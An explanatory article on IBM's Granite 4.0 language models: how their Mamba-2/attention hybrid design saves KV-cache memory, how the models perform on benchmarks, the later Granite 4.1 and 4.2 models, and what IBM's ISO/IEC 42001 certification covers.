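# IBM Granite 4.0, its hybrid architecture and its ISO/IEC 42001 certification

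## What IBM released in October 2025

Granite 4.0 is a family of large language models from IBM, which released the first four on 2 October 2025 for anyone to download. Three of the four have an unusual internal design that, by IBM's figures, can cut the memory needed for long texts and many simultaneous users by over 70%. (IBM's newer Granite 4.1 language models went back to the standard design.) *IBM Granite 4.0*, the release post by Soule and Bergmann, also announced three governance measures. An outside auditor had certified the management system behind Granite against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. IBM had begun to sign its model files cryptographically, so that anyone who downloads them can check that they came from IBM unaltered. It had also opened a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne, offering up to $100,000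 to people who find flaws in the models or ways around their safeguards.

### How such a model works

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, adds a likely one to the text and repeats. Given "The capital of France is", an example from VentureBeat's launch-day report, a model can produce "Paris" even though the word isn't in the prompt. It can do this because of its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts bit by bit to improve its predictions. A "3B" model has three billion parameters. Users download the parameters as a set of files called a checkpoint.

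Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The central part of a transformer is attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In "the engineer restarted the server because it had frozen", the model uses attention to connect "it" with "server". An attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. Later tokens match against the key, and the value holds what the token contributes if the match is good. Because later tokens need the same keys and values, the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

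The KV cache explains most of what is unusual about Granite 4.0. According to the PyTorch machine-learning project, each new token adds another key and value to the cache, and each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache. Once texts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the cache is among the largest uses of memory on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. A Mamba-2 layer avoids this growth by processing the text in order and updating a fixed-size summary. IBM's hybrid models combine many Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers.

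Two of the hybrids also use a mixture of experts (MoE), which reduces computation but not the size of the cache. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. An MoE model divides part of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The largest Granite 4.0 model has 32 billion parameters but uses 9 billion for any one token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic as a 9B model. It still needs as much memory as a 32B model because the next token may use different experts, so hardware chosen to fit the "9B active" figure on a product page would have too little memory.

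### The four models

Two model cards, IBM's *granite-4.0-h-small* and IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base* (2025), give these specifications:

| Model | Design | Parameters (active per token) | Layers | Experts (active per token) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Small | Hybrid, MoE | 32B (9B) | 4 attention, 36 Mamba-2 | 72 (10) | 22.5 trillion |
| H-Tiny | Hybrid, MoE | 7B (1B) | 4 attention, 36 Mamba-2 | 64 (6) | 22.5 trillion |
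| H-Micro | Hybrid, dense | 3B (3B) | 4 attention, 36 Mamba-2 | none | 17.5 trillion |
| Micro | Plain transformer, dense | 3B (3B) | 40 attention | none | 14.5 trillion |

IBM's documentation describes H-Small as the workhorse, for jobs such as retrieval-augmented generation (the software looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them) and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. H-Tiny and H-Micro are for local machines and for tasks that need quick answers. IBM also suggests using H-Micro within a larger system for function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

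IBM included Micro because most software for running language models was designed for transformers, and some of it could not yet run hybrids well at release. IBM's documentation recommends Micro for those cases and names two: llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and PEFT, a library for adapting models with less computation.

Each of the four comes as a base model and an instruct model. IBM's *Granite 4.0 language models*, the project's code page, defines a base model as the checkpoint after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. An instruct model is trained further for dialogue, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. For H-Small, IBM did this with worked examples, then with reinforcement learning (which rewards better answers), and also merged several versions of the model into one. Most users want the instruct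 model. The base model is for developers to build on, and IBM warns on its model card that it "has not undergone any safety alignment". Five days after the release, IBM gave the instruct models a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text, to steer them towards professional, accurate and safe answers.

Earlier Granite versions had a switch that turned step-by-step reasoning on or off. During training, IBM found that separate models did better both with and without this reasoning, so it released the instruct models first and promised "Thinking" models for later in the autumn. It also planned to release a larger Medium model and a group of much smaller Nano models by the end of 2025. The Nano models, with roughly 1 billion and 350 million parameters, came out on 28 October (IBM, *Granite 4.0 Nano*, 2025). IBM again offered each size as a hybrid and as a plain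 transformer.

### Where the design came from

IBM had been making Granite models for two years by then. It introduced the series in September 2023 as part of watsonx, its suite of AI software for businesses. SiliconANGLE's *IBM debuts Granite series of hardware-efficient language models* (2023) gives the date as September 7. In October 2024, IBM released Granite 3.0, which included 8B and 2B models trained on over 12 trillion tokens and two small mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, all free to download (IBM, 2024). All of these Granite models were conventional transformers.

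The Mamba part came from Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton, who introduced Mamba in 2023 and the simpler, faster Mamba-2 in 2024. IBM then worked with both of them, and with Minjia Zhang of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, on Bamba, an experimental hybrid with 9 billion parameters. According to the four institutions' *Bamba-9B-v2*, they designed the model together and IBM did most of the training, using Dao and Gu's code. They released a first version at Christmas 2024, after 2 trillion training tokens, and a second in spring 2025, after about another trillion. The team had 192 GPUs and says it could not match the 10 trillion or more tokens that its competitors used.

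The Bamba team measured the model at 2 to 2.5 times the speed of transformers of similar size. Its second version averaged 62.6 across nine standard benchmarks, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 60.8, which had trained on nearly five times as much data. IBM's own Granite 3 8B, a plain transformer, scored 64.3 in the same comparison and had a wider lead on a harder set of tests. The case for a hybrid Granite was that Bamba ran much faster and had come fairly close in quality with a fraction of the data. IBM did not yet have a hybrid that beat its best transformer on quality, but it was betting that more training would close the gap.

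The first sign of that bet was a preview of H-Tiny, which Soule and Bergmann presented in *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview* in spring 2025. The model had been trained on 2.5 trillion of a planned 15 trillion or more tokens, and they advised businesses not to rely on it yet. They expected the finished model that summer, in a line-up with Small and Medium, and wrote that every Granite 4.0 model would be a hybrid. IBM released four models in October, without Medium and with one plain transformer, Micro. It had spent part of the intervening time getting the developers of the main programs for running models to support its hybrid design, and Micro was meant for cases where that support was unfinished.

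### Training data

IBM drew the training text for all four models from one corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Soule and Bergmann name DataComp-LM and GneissWeb, both large collections of filtered web text, as well as Wikipedia and parts of a third collection, TxT360. They also mention "other enterprise-relevant sources" without listing them or giving proportions. They describe the corpus as carefully curated and ethically acquired, but an outsider cannot check this from a partial list. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a disclosure form that the research centre collects from AI developers, IBM states that it does not use customers' prompts from watsonx to train Granite.

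Pretraining ran in four stages. The first used a general mixture of text, the second a mixture with more code and mathematics, and the last two used high-quality data while IBM gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the parameters. H-Micro and Micro trained on the same number of tokens in every stage but the second, where H-Micro trained on 5 trillion and Micro on 2 trillion. This difference makes it harder to isolate the hybrid design's effect on quality, even though the two 3B models have the same number of layers and used the same corpus. If H-Micro does better on a coding test, the reason may be its 3 trillion extra tokens from the stage richest in code and mathematics, rather than its Mamba-2 layers.

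IBM trained the models on samples of up to 512,000 tokens and validated their performance on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The model card also gives the 128,000 figure, though Soule and Bergmann write that longer inputs are possible in theory. The instruct models support twelve languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, but most of the instruction training was in English, and IBM cautions that quality may be lower in other languages.

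### What users may do, and what IBM covers

IBM released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use them for research or business, modify them, and build them into products for sale without paying IBM. Under IBM's *Naming guidance*, people who publish a modified version should put their own name before "Granite" and must not imply that IBM made or endorsed it, because Granite is a registered trademark.

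IBM calls the models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact, because it means only that anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish, found the weights of both the base and instruct versions of H-Small on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It found no training code, listed the scientific paper as forthcoming, and classed the data as a mix of available and internal datasets. A company can therefore run, test and change Granite 4.0, but it could not rebuild the model from scratch or search all of its training data.

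A model may reproduce text or code that belongs to someone else, and the owner may then sue the business that used it. IBM also offers an indemnity that covers the cost of such third-party intellectual property claims, with no upper limit. The policy dates from the first Granite models, when IBM (2023) extended to them the protection it already gave buyers of its hardware and software. For Granite 4.0, the indemnity applies only to content generated on watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for building and running AI applications, so it does not cover a business that downloads the same checkpoint from Hugging Face and runs it elsewhere.

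This is slightly at odds with IBM's main argument for Granite 4.0, that a business can afford to run it on its own machines. Kate Soule, who leads technical product management for IBM's models, made that argument in an interview with IBM's in-house publication. She said customers often build a trial system on a very large model, then work out how many GPUs they would have to maintain, possibly on their own premises, and how long their users will wait for an answer. At that point, they start looking for a smaller model. As an example, she described a 3B model that handles 128,000 tokens in four gigabytes of memory, which would fit on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

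The typical buyer is a company with many routine tasks, such as answering support queries, pulling facts out of contracts and calling other programs in the right format. The accounting firm EY and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin tested the models before release. Soule said that complex reasoning would always need much bigger models and that IBM was concentrating on "bread-and-butter enterprise skills". IBM envisions companies using Granite for the many easy steps and sending their few hard problems to a large model from another developer.

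## How the hybrid architecture saves memory and how well the models perform

### Inside a Mamba-2 layer

IBM's case for running Granite 4.0 on a company's own machines rests mainly on the Mamba-2 layers. The fixed-size summary that such a layer keeps is a block of numbers called the state. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, define the calculation with two equations:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

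$$y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for token number $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that token, and $y_t$ is the output. For every token, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input.
2. It multiplies the old state by $A_t$, which in Mamba-2 amounts to a single number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 preserves the state and a value near 0 erases it.
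3. It adds the new token's contribution, $B_t x_t$. $B_t$ determines which parts of the state change, and by how much.
4. It uses $C_t$ to take a weighted sum of the state, and that sum is the output.

If $A_t$ is 0.9 for ten tokens in a row, about 35% of an earlier token's contribution remains (0.9 to the tenth power). If $A_t$ stays at 1, all of it remains. Developers who join several documents into one long training sequence can set $A_t$ to 0 at each boundary so that nothing carries over from one document to the next.

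Earlier models of this kind used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, so they couldn't keep a customer's name while letting filler words fade. The first Mamba made all three depend on the input. Mamba-2 simplified $A_t$ to one number, which makes the model slightly less flexible but lets a GPU do most of the computation as matrix multiplication, the operation it performs fastest. In Dao and Gu's measurements, the new calculation ran two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba's. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a heavily optimised attention program, at about 2,000 tokens, and was six times as fast at 16,000.

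The speed-up was possible because Mamba-2 and attention layers are mathematically similar. Written out in full, the Mamba-2 output for a token is a sum over all earlier tokens, in which $B$ acts like attention's key, $x$ like its value, and $C$ like the query that the layer matches against the keys. An attention layer stores every key and value separately, whereas a Mamba-2 layer stores them already added together.

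### Why IBM kept some attention

Adding everything together loses detail. A support agent's model may need an exact order number from 50,000 tokens earlier, which a fixed-size state may no longer hold. Researchers test this with associative recall, in which a model sees a list of paired items and must then supply the missing half of a pair. Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 did much better at this than the first Mamba, and that accuracy kept rising as they enlarged the state from 16 to 64 to 256. Granite's hybrids use a state size of 128. A larger state holds more pairs, but any fixed-size state can hold only a limited number.

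Attention layers don't have this limit, and adding just a few improves a model noticeably. Dao and Gu trained versions of a small 48-layer model that differed only in how many layers used attention, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 8.60 with no attention layers, 8.38 with one, and 8.26 with six, the best result, but it rose to 8.50 with 24. A standard transformer scored 8.68. At 2.7 billion parameters, a model with 58 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers averaged 61.0 on a set of standard tests, against 60.2 for both the pure Mamba-2 model and the transformer. Dao and Gu concluded that models work best when about 10% of their layers use attention, and that the exact positions of these layers matter little if they are spaced out and kept away from both ends.

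IBM uses nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, so attention makes up the same 10% of layers. But the evidence for this ratio comes from far smaller training runs. The 2.7B models were trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 22.5 trillion for H-Small.

Soule and Bergmann, writing for IBM, say the Mamba-2 layers handle the global context and attention parses the local context in finer detail. Dao and Gu, who invented Mamba-2, suggest instead that attention looks up particular earlier tokens, so the state doesn't have to preserve everything. Their explanation fits the order-number case better, since the number may be a long way back. It also fits Soule and Bergmann's remark that transformers keep an advantage at in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt and has to refer back to them. But Dao and Gu offer it as a hypothesis, and neither account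 includes a test on Granite.

H-Small and H-Tiny pass the output of each Mamba-2 or attention layer through a mixture of experts (MoE). They are IBM's first MoE models with shared experts, which process every token regardless of which other experts are selected. The shared part is meant to learn what is useful for all tokens, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts can specialise. It is twice as wide as an ordinary expert, according to IBM's model card. H-Micro uses a conventional dense block instead of a mixture of experts.

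The hybrids also don't use positional encoding. Attention processes all tokens at once and doesn't by itself account for their order, so most transformers add position information to each token. The plain Micro model does this with rotary encoding (RoPE), a common method that some research has found to work poorly on texts longer than those in training. Mamba-2 layers read tokens in sequence, which preserves their order, and Soule and Bergmann report that the hybrids didn't need the added position information. Leaving it out removes one obstacle to very long inputs, but the limits of a fixed-size state remain.

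### Computation and memory grow at different rates

Attention uses both computation and memory, and IBM's release post does not distinguish between the two. An attention layer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons and a text of 2,000 takes about 2 million. Doubling the length quadruples the computation but only doubles the memory used by the KV cache.

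A transformer's cache grows in proportion to the length of the context. Soule and Bergmann write that when the context doubles, the number of calculations a transformer must perform "(and store in memory)" quadruples, and SiliconANGLE (2025) made the same claim about RAM. The error about memory becomes large over long texts. Going from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 multiplies both the length and the cache by 32, but quadratic growth would multiply the cache by 1,024. A program could store the whole table of comparisons between tokens, which would take quadratic memory, but modern attention software works through the table in blocks and discards each one.

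The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

cache bytes = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens × sessions

The 2 accounts for each token having both a key and a value. An attention layer makes several comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and groups of heads can share keys and values to save space. H-Small has 32 attention heads but 8 sets of keys and values, called KV heads, so its cache is already a quarter of the size it would be without sharing.

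Take an 8B transformer with 40 attention layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) values. These are the dimensions that IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives for a model that the company released later. Each token takes up 163,840 bytes, and a session of 131,072 tokens takes about 21.5 GB. With Mamba-2 in all but 4 of the layers, the same session takes about 2.1 GB. The weights add 16 GB in either case:

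| Workload | 40 attention layers | 4 attention layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of 4,096 tokens | 16.7 GB | 16.1 GB | 4% |
| One session of 131,072 tokens | 37.5 GB | 18.1 GB | 52% |
| Three sessions of 131,072 tokens | 80.4 GB | 22.4 GB | 72% |
| Eight sessions of 131,072 tokens | 187.8 GB | 33.2 GB | 82% |

This leaves out the Mamba-2 state, which is small. H-Small has 128 Mamba-2 heads per layer. If each head has a width of 64 or 128, the usual sizes, the state takes up between 75 and 150 megabytes per session.

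IBM's claim of an "over 70%" memory saving is therefore plausible for the use IBM intends, with long inputs and several sessions at once, but wrong for someone who asks short questions one at a time. The Decoder reported the claim as "up to 70 percent", a safer reading for most users, although the saving can be higher.

The claim is weakest for H-Small, IBM's largest model. Its attention layers have the same dimensions as those used above, so its cache also takes about 2.1 GB per full-length session. But it must store all 32 billion parameters, which take 64 GB at 16 bits. Compared with a hypothetical model that had 40 attention layers but was otherwise identical, H-Small would save 23% with one full-length session and 66% with eight, and would need eleven to pass 70%.

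Soule's example of a 3B model that handles 128,000 tokens in 4 GB assumed 8-bit precision, according to IBM. At that precision, H-Micro's weights take 3 GB and its cache adds at most 1.1 GB, so the figure holds. The plain Micro wouldn't fit, because its cache alone would take over 5 GB even with 8-bit values.

### Speed

According to IBM's documentation, the hybrids run inference twice as fast as similar models, particularly with long texts and many sessions. Soule and Bergmann add that total output keeps rising at workloads where most models become very slow or run out of memory on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. These claims are plausible because a smaller cache leaves room for more sessions and gives the GPU less to read for each new token.

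How much a user benefits depends on the software. At release, the widely used vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library had optimised support, but work on speed was unfinished in llama.cpp and in MLX, which runs models on Apple computers. On phones, the speed advantage can reverse. One of the small Nano hybrids, converted for Google's LiteRT-LM software, runs more slowly for its size than pure-attention models, according to Hugging Face's *granite-4.0-h-1b*. The software could not yet run the Mamba-2 calculation on a phone's graphics chip, so the main processor had to do it. The conversion preserved the memory saving. Hugging Face's *granite-4.0-h-350m*, on a still smaller model, describes memory use as nearly flat as the text grows.

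### How good the answers are

IBM emphasised three tests that resemble office work. IFEval measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. H-Small averages 87.55 on it, according to IBM's model card. The most independent result is also on IFEval. Soule and Bergmann report that in Stanford's HELM evaluations, H-Small beat every open-weight model on this test except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. On version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v3), H-Small scores 64.69, which IBM says matches much larger models at a lower price. MTRAG tests conversations about retrieved documents, including questions that the documents can't answer. IBM reports scores of 73 for H-Small and 72 for Micro.

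That last pair of numbers makes it hard to credit the hybrid design for the models' performance, because Micro is a plain transformer with less than a tenth of H-Small's parameters. Soule and Bergmann attribute most of the gain in accuracy over earlier Granite models to better training methods and data, and point out that even Micro clearly outperforms Granite 3.3 8B.

Micro and H-Micro are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, and neither wins overall. These are scores from IBM's card:

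| Benchmark | What it tests | Micro (transformer) | H-Micro (hybrid) | H-Small (hybrid, MoE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 65.98 | 67.43 | 78.44 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 72.48 | 69.36 | 81.62 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 85.45 | 81.35 | 87.27 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 82.31 | 84.32 | 87.55 |
| ArenaHard | Difficult open-ended requests | 25.84 | 36.15 | 46.48 |
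| BFCL v3 | Function calling | 59.98 | 57.56 | 64.69 |

Despite its extra training on code and mathematics, H-Micro scored lower on GSM8K and on function calling, the job for which IBM recommends it. But it scored much higher on open-ended requests and on mathematics in several languages (44.48 against 28.56). It is fair to conclude that the hybrid design gave IBM about the same quality with a tenth of the cache, which makes it a good choice for long texts.

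### Nano, and the models that did not appear

The Nano models use the hybrid design at sizes small enough for phones. According to IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base*, the larger hybrid keeps the pattern of 4 attention and 36 Mamba-2 layers, while the 350-million-parameter one has 4 and 28. The memory saving matters more on small devices. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the non-hybrid 1B model needs a cache of about 2.7 GB, as much memory as many phones have available for an app, while the hybrid needs about 0.27 GB.

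Medium and the "Thinking" models, which IBM had also promised for 2025, seem never to have come out as part of Granite 4.0. IBM's documentation lists eight models, the four from the launch and the four Nano models. On 1 December 2026, IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page on Hugging Face showed no separate collection for either.

### Granite 4.1 and the return to transformers

In April 2026, IBM released Granite 4.1 in 3B, 8B and 30B sizes. All three are dense transformers, with attention in every layer, rotary position encoding and no experts. IBM trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, a third fewer than it used for H-Small, and reported that the 8B model "consistently matches or outperforms" H-Small.

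The 8B model beats H-Small on many tests but not all. By IBM's figures, it leads on ArenaHard (68.98 to 46.48), a set of mathematics problems from DeepMind (80.07 to 59.33) and function calling (68.27 to 64.69). It trails on MMLU (73.84 to 78.44), a multilingual version of MMLU (64.84 to 69.69), BigCodeBench, which tests practical programming (35.00 to 46.23), and AttaQ, which tests safety (81.19 to 86.64). H-Small's lead in general knowledge is unsurprising, as it has four times as many parameters in which to store facts.

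IBM changed the training as well as the architecture, so the results don't show that transformers are better than hybrids. Granite 4.1 went through four rounds of reinforcement learning aimed at different skills. The round for chat raised scores on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, by about 19 points on average. After the final round, for mathematics, the DeepMind scores were about 23 points higher than before any reinforcement learning, a gain larger than the 8B model's lead over H-Small. IBM could presumably have given a hybrid the same training.

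IBM's announcement explains the change only briefly, describing the new architecture as simpler and therefore more flexible for fine-tuning, the further training that customers do on their own data. This is consistent with the incomplete support for the Granite 4.0 hybrids in PEFT, the fine-tuning library. But a dense model can still be a hybrid, as H-Micro is, so simplicity explains why IBM dropped the experts more directly than why it also dropped Mamba-2. The announcement doesn't discuss the memory that Mamba-2 had saved.

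The formula above shows what users gave up. This table assumes 16-bit values and sessions of 131,072 tokens:

| Model | Weights | Cache per session | Total, one session | Total, eight sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 64 GB | 2.1 GB | 66.1 GB | 81.2 GB |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 16 GB | 21.5 GB | 37.5 GB | 187.8 GB |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 60 GB | 34.4 GB | 94.4 GB | 334.9 GB |

For one or two long sessions, the 8B model needs less memory than H-Small because its weights are smaller. With three or more, H-Small needs less. A company that mostly handles short requests is better off with Granite 4.1, while one that runs many agents over long documents, the customer IBM described in October 2025, may be better off with H-Small. IBM also offers 8-bit versions of Granite 4.1 that halve the memory for the weights, but this makes the cache a larger share of the total.

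### Granite 4.2

IBM kept the transformer design for Granite 4.2, which it released in August 2026 in the same three sizes. IBM's *Granite 4.2* documentation calls the family dense, and Replicate's copy of the 8B model card, *Granite-4.2-8B*, describes a transformer with 32 attention heads, 8 KV heads and rotary encoding, as in Granite 4.1. IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* again gives a practical reason, which is that a dense architecture supports "broad compatibility".

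The main addition in Granite 4.2 is step-by-step reasoning. IBM reversed its Granite 4.0 decision to split Instruct and Thinking models, so a single Granite 4.2 model can reason in full, reason briefly or answer directly. IBM reports that with reasoning, the 8B model scores 86.67 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 47.67 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

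Reasoning also brings back the memory problem that Mamba-2 was meant to solve, because every reasoning token goes into the cache. If the 8B model has kept its predecessor's layer count and head size, 8,192 tokens of reasoning add 1.3 GB per session, ten times what they would add in H-Small.

Not all developers have joined IBM in moving away from hybrid models. Nvidia launched its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 with a model that combines Mamba-2 layers, a few attention layers and a mixture of experts. It planned larger versions for 2026.

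## What the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers and whether Granite was first

IBM's return to plain transformers did not affect its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the auditor certified how IBM manages Granite's development rather than any particular model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the standard in December 2023. Organisations of any size can apply it, whether they develop, sell or only use AI.

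### What the standard requires

Auditors examine an organisation's AI management system (AIMS), which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and controls it uses to run its AI work, not a piece of software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

An organisation first decides which activities and AI systems its management system will cover. A large company can limit this scope to one division. Top managers then write an AI policy, in which they must commit to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system.

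Staff then carry out a risk assessment. They identify what could go wrong for the organisation, individuals and society, estimate how likely it is, and compare the result with the organisation's own criteria for acceptable risk. They also carry out an impact assessment, which covers effects on people, including those of foreseeable misuse. For example, the developer of a model that summarises job applications would have to consider that a customer might use it to reject applicants automatically.

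The organisation chooses controls to deal with these risks. An annex lists 38, such as recording where data came from, keeping logs while a system is in use, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The organisation does not have to adopt them all and can add its own, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it included and left out. A designated manager must accept any remaining risk.

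After that, the organisation must audit itself at planned intervals and report the results to management. When it finds a failure to meet a requirement (a nonconformity), it must correct it, look for the cause, check whether the same failure could happen elsewhere, and keep evidence of what it did.

### What an auditor checks

Suppose the developer of the job-application model has made fairness one of its objectives. Under the standard's guidance, that objective should shape data collection, training and testing, for instance through a required test for bias. The company decides to run every test application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and to hold back any version of the model whose assessment changes in more than 5% of cases.

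An auditor would ask for the written rule and the results for a recent release. If one version had scored 8%, the auditor would want the record of who decided what to do about it. Skipping the test, or releasing the 8% version without the approval the team's own rules required, would be a nonconformity.

The auditor would not normally run the test, and the standard contains no figure to compare with the company's 5%. A competitor could choose 20%, meet that, and receive the same certificate. An auditor could still object to a limit that contradicted the company's own impact assessment. But the guidance is only that fairness should be "acceptable for the use case", and the company mostly decides what is acceptable. If a model misses its target, the guidance is to reconsider the intended use or manage the shortfall, so failing the test does not automatically prevent a release.

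### How certification works

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify companies against them. Companies hire a certification body for that, and IBM hired the American firm Schellman. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), by one of Schellman's auditors, describes an audit in two stages. In stage 1, which takes one or two days, auditors review the documents and meet the people responsible for the system. The company then usually has four to twelve weeks to deal with any weaknesses. In stage 2, which takes three to nine days or more, auditors test whether the company does what its documents require.

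A company can have nonconformities and still pass. Under the general procedures in Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes*, the client must analyse the cause of each one and correct it. If Schellman can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months, it repeats stage 2. The audit team recommends a result, and a separate decision-maker at Schellman accepts or rejects it.

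The certificate lasts three years, after which the company needs a renewal audit. In between, the auditors return every year for a surveillance audit that takes about a third as long as the original audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

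Accreditation is a check on certification bodies themselves. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) assesses their competence, consistency and impartiality, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. Unaccredited bodies can also issue certificates, but buyers have less reason to trust them. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for firms that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

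### IBM's certificate

*IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, reports that the audit took under three months and ended with no non-conformities. It describes the certificate as accredited and gives its scope as the management system for Granite language models, so IBM's Granite time-series models appear to fall outside it. The auditor, Schellman, was the first certification body that ANAB recognised for this standard, in 2024.

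The auditors reported no nonconformities, a better result than IBM needed for certification. They may still have found things to improve, because a company can fix problems from stage 1 before they count as nonconformities. In IBM's launch post, Soule and Bergmann called the audit "extensive" and "months-long". By Tamura's figures, however, the two stages typically take four to eleven days in total, perhaps more at a company of IBM's size. Much of the three months was probably the interval between the stages.

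The exact date of the certification is uncertain. Gauthier and Leist don't give one, and Soule and Bergmann wrote in a post published on 2 October 2025 that it had happened "earlier this month". Taken literally, that means 1 or 2 October, but they may have drafted the sentence in September. Either way, Schellman finished its audit before IBM released Granite 4.0.

The stated scope has no version number, so it covers Granite 4.1, 4.2 and later language models as long as IBM develops them under the same system and keeps the certificate. Schellman does not have to audit each release, but IBM must repeat its risk assessment when it makes significant changes, and the surveillance auditors can ask to see it. The first surveillance audit was due by early October 2026. In late November, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page, which also covers Granite 4.2 and 5.0, still described the management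 system as certified. This suggests that IBM passed, since Schellman requires clients to stop advertising a suspended or withdrawn certificate.

That page words the scope correctly, but Soule and Bergmann's launch post called the Granite 4.0 models themselves "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification", and TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* repeated that the models were certified. Schellman's *ISO 27001 Certification Marketing Guidelines*, which cover the related standard for information security, bar clients from implying that "a product, service, or process" is certified. Schellman's *HDS Certification Marketing Guidelines* contain the same rule for another scheme, so it very likely applies to ISO/IEC 42001 too. ISO also tells companies not to suggest that it has certified a product.

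In the launch post, Soule and Bergmann described the certificate and concluded that organisations could "confidently build" with Granite 4.0 in highly regulated industries and mission-critical systems. The certificate is evidence that IBM had an orderly way of considering risks, but it can't show that a model is reliable enough for a particular hospital or bank, because the risk depends on how the hospital or bank uses the model. The standard's annex on different industries suggests combining it with specialised standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices.

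### What the certificate is worth

The best reason to value the certificate is that auditors can see things that users can't. Users can download Granite and test it, but that won't show them how IBM approved its training data, who signed off a release, or how IBM handles fault reports. Schellman could ask for the records and question the staff. This access is particularly important for training data because IBM has published only a partial list of its sources. Gauthier and Leist describe an internal system that tracks metadata and licences for more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. If IBM's statement of applicability includes the standard's control on data provenance, as one would expect, Schellman will have looked for evidence that IBM records where its data came from.

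Repeat audits also help. A company that lets its procedures lapse after the first audit has to explain any nonconformity the auditors find and risks losing the certificate. People who download an open-weight model for free usually have no contract that would let them demand such checks themselves.

But IBM chose the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk, and outsiders know little about those choices. ServiceNow, a business-software company, publishes a scope statement that names the systems covered, its role as producer and provider, and the version and date of its statement of applicability. Gauthier and Leist's announcement refers to Granite language models but gives none of the other details, and no certificate number. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes a public directory where buyers can check whether a certificate is in force. To judge how demanding IBM's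 controls are, buyers would need to ask IBM for the statement of applicability.

The certificate is also a poor guide to how safe a given model is. The Granite 4.0 base models, which have had no safety alignment, come under the same certified system as the instruct models. This isn't improper, since a well-run developer can choose to release an unaligned model with a clear warning. Safety also varies among the finished models. H-Small did better than the newer Granite 4.1 8B on the AttaQ safety test. Because the certificate applies equally to both, a company choosing between them would learn more from results like these and from testing both models on its own task.

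### Whether Granite was first

IBM made stronger claims than Schellman about Granite being first. In its launch post, IBM called the Granite models "the world's first open models" to be certified, and David Cox, its vice-president for AI models, called Granite the first open model family to meet the standard. In their headline, Gauthier and Leist called IBM the "first major open-source AI model developer" to be certified. In the same announcement, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, called IBM only "one of the first open-source AI model providers to be certified".

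At least two developers of open-weight models had announced certificates about a year earlier. The China Quality Certification Centre (CQC) certified Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, on 28 August 2024. According to CQC (2024), this was also the first such certificate from IQNET, an international network of certification bodies. Alibaba had already released most of its Qwen2 models under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Granite's. But CQC's notice doesn't state the certificate's scope or mention Qwen or accreditation. Alibaba Cloud also sells computing and many other AI services, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers Qwen's development.

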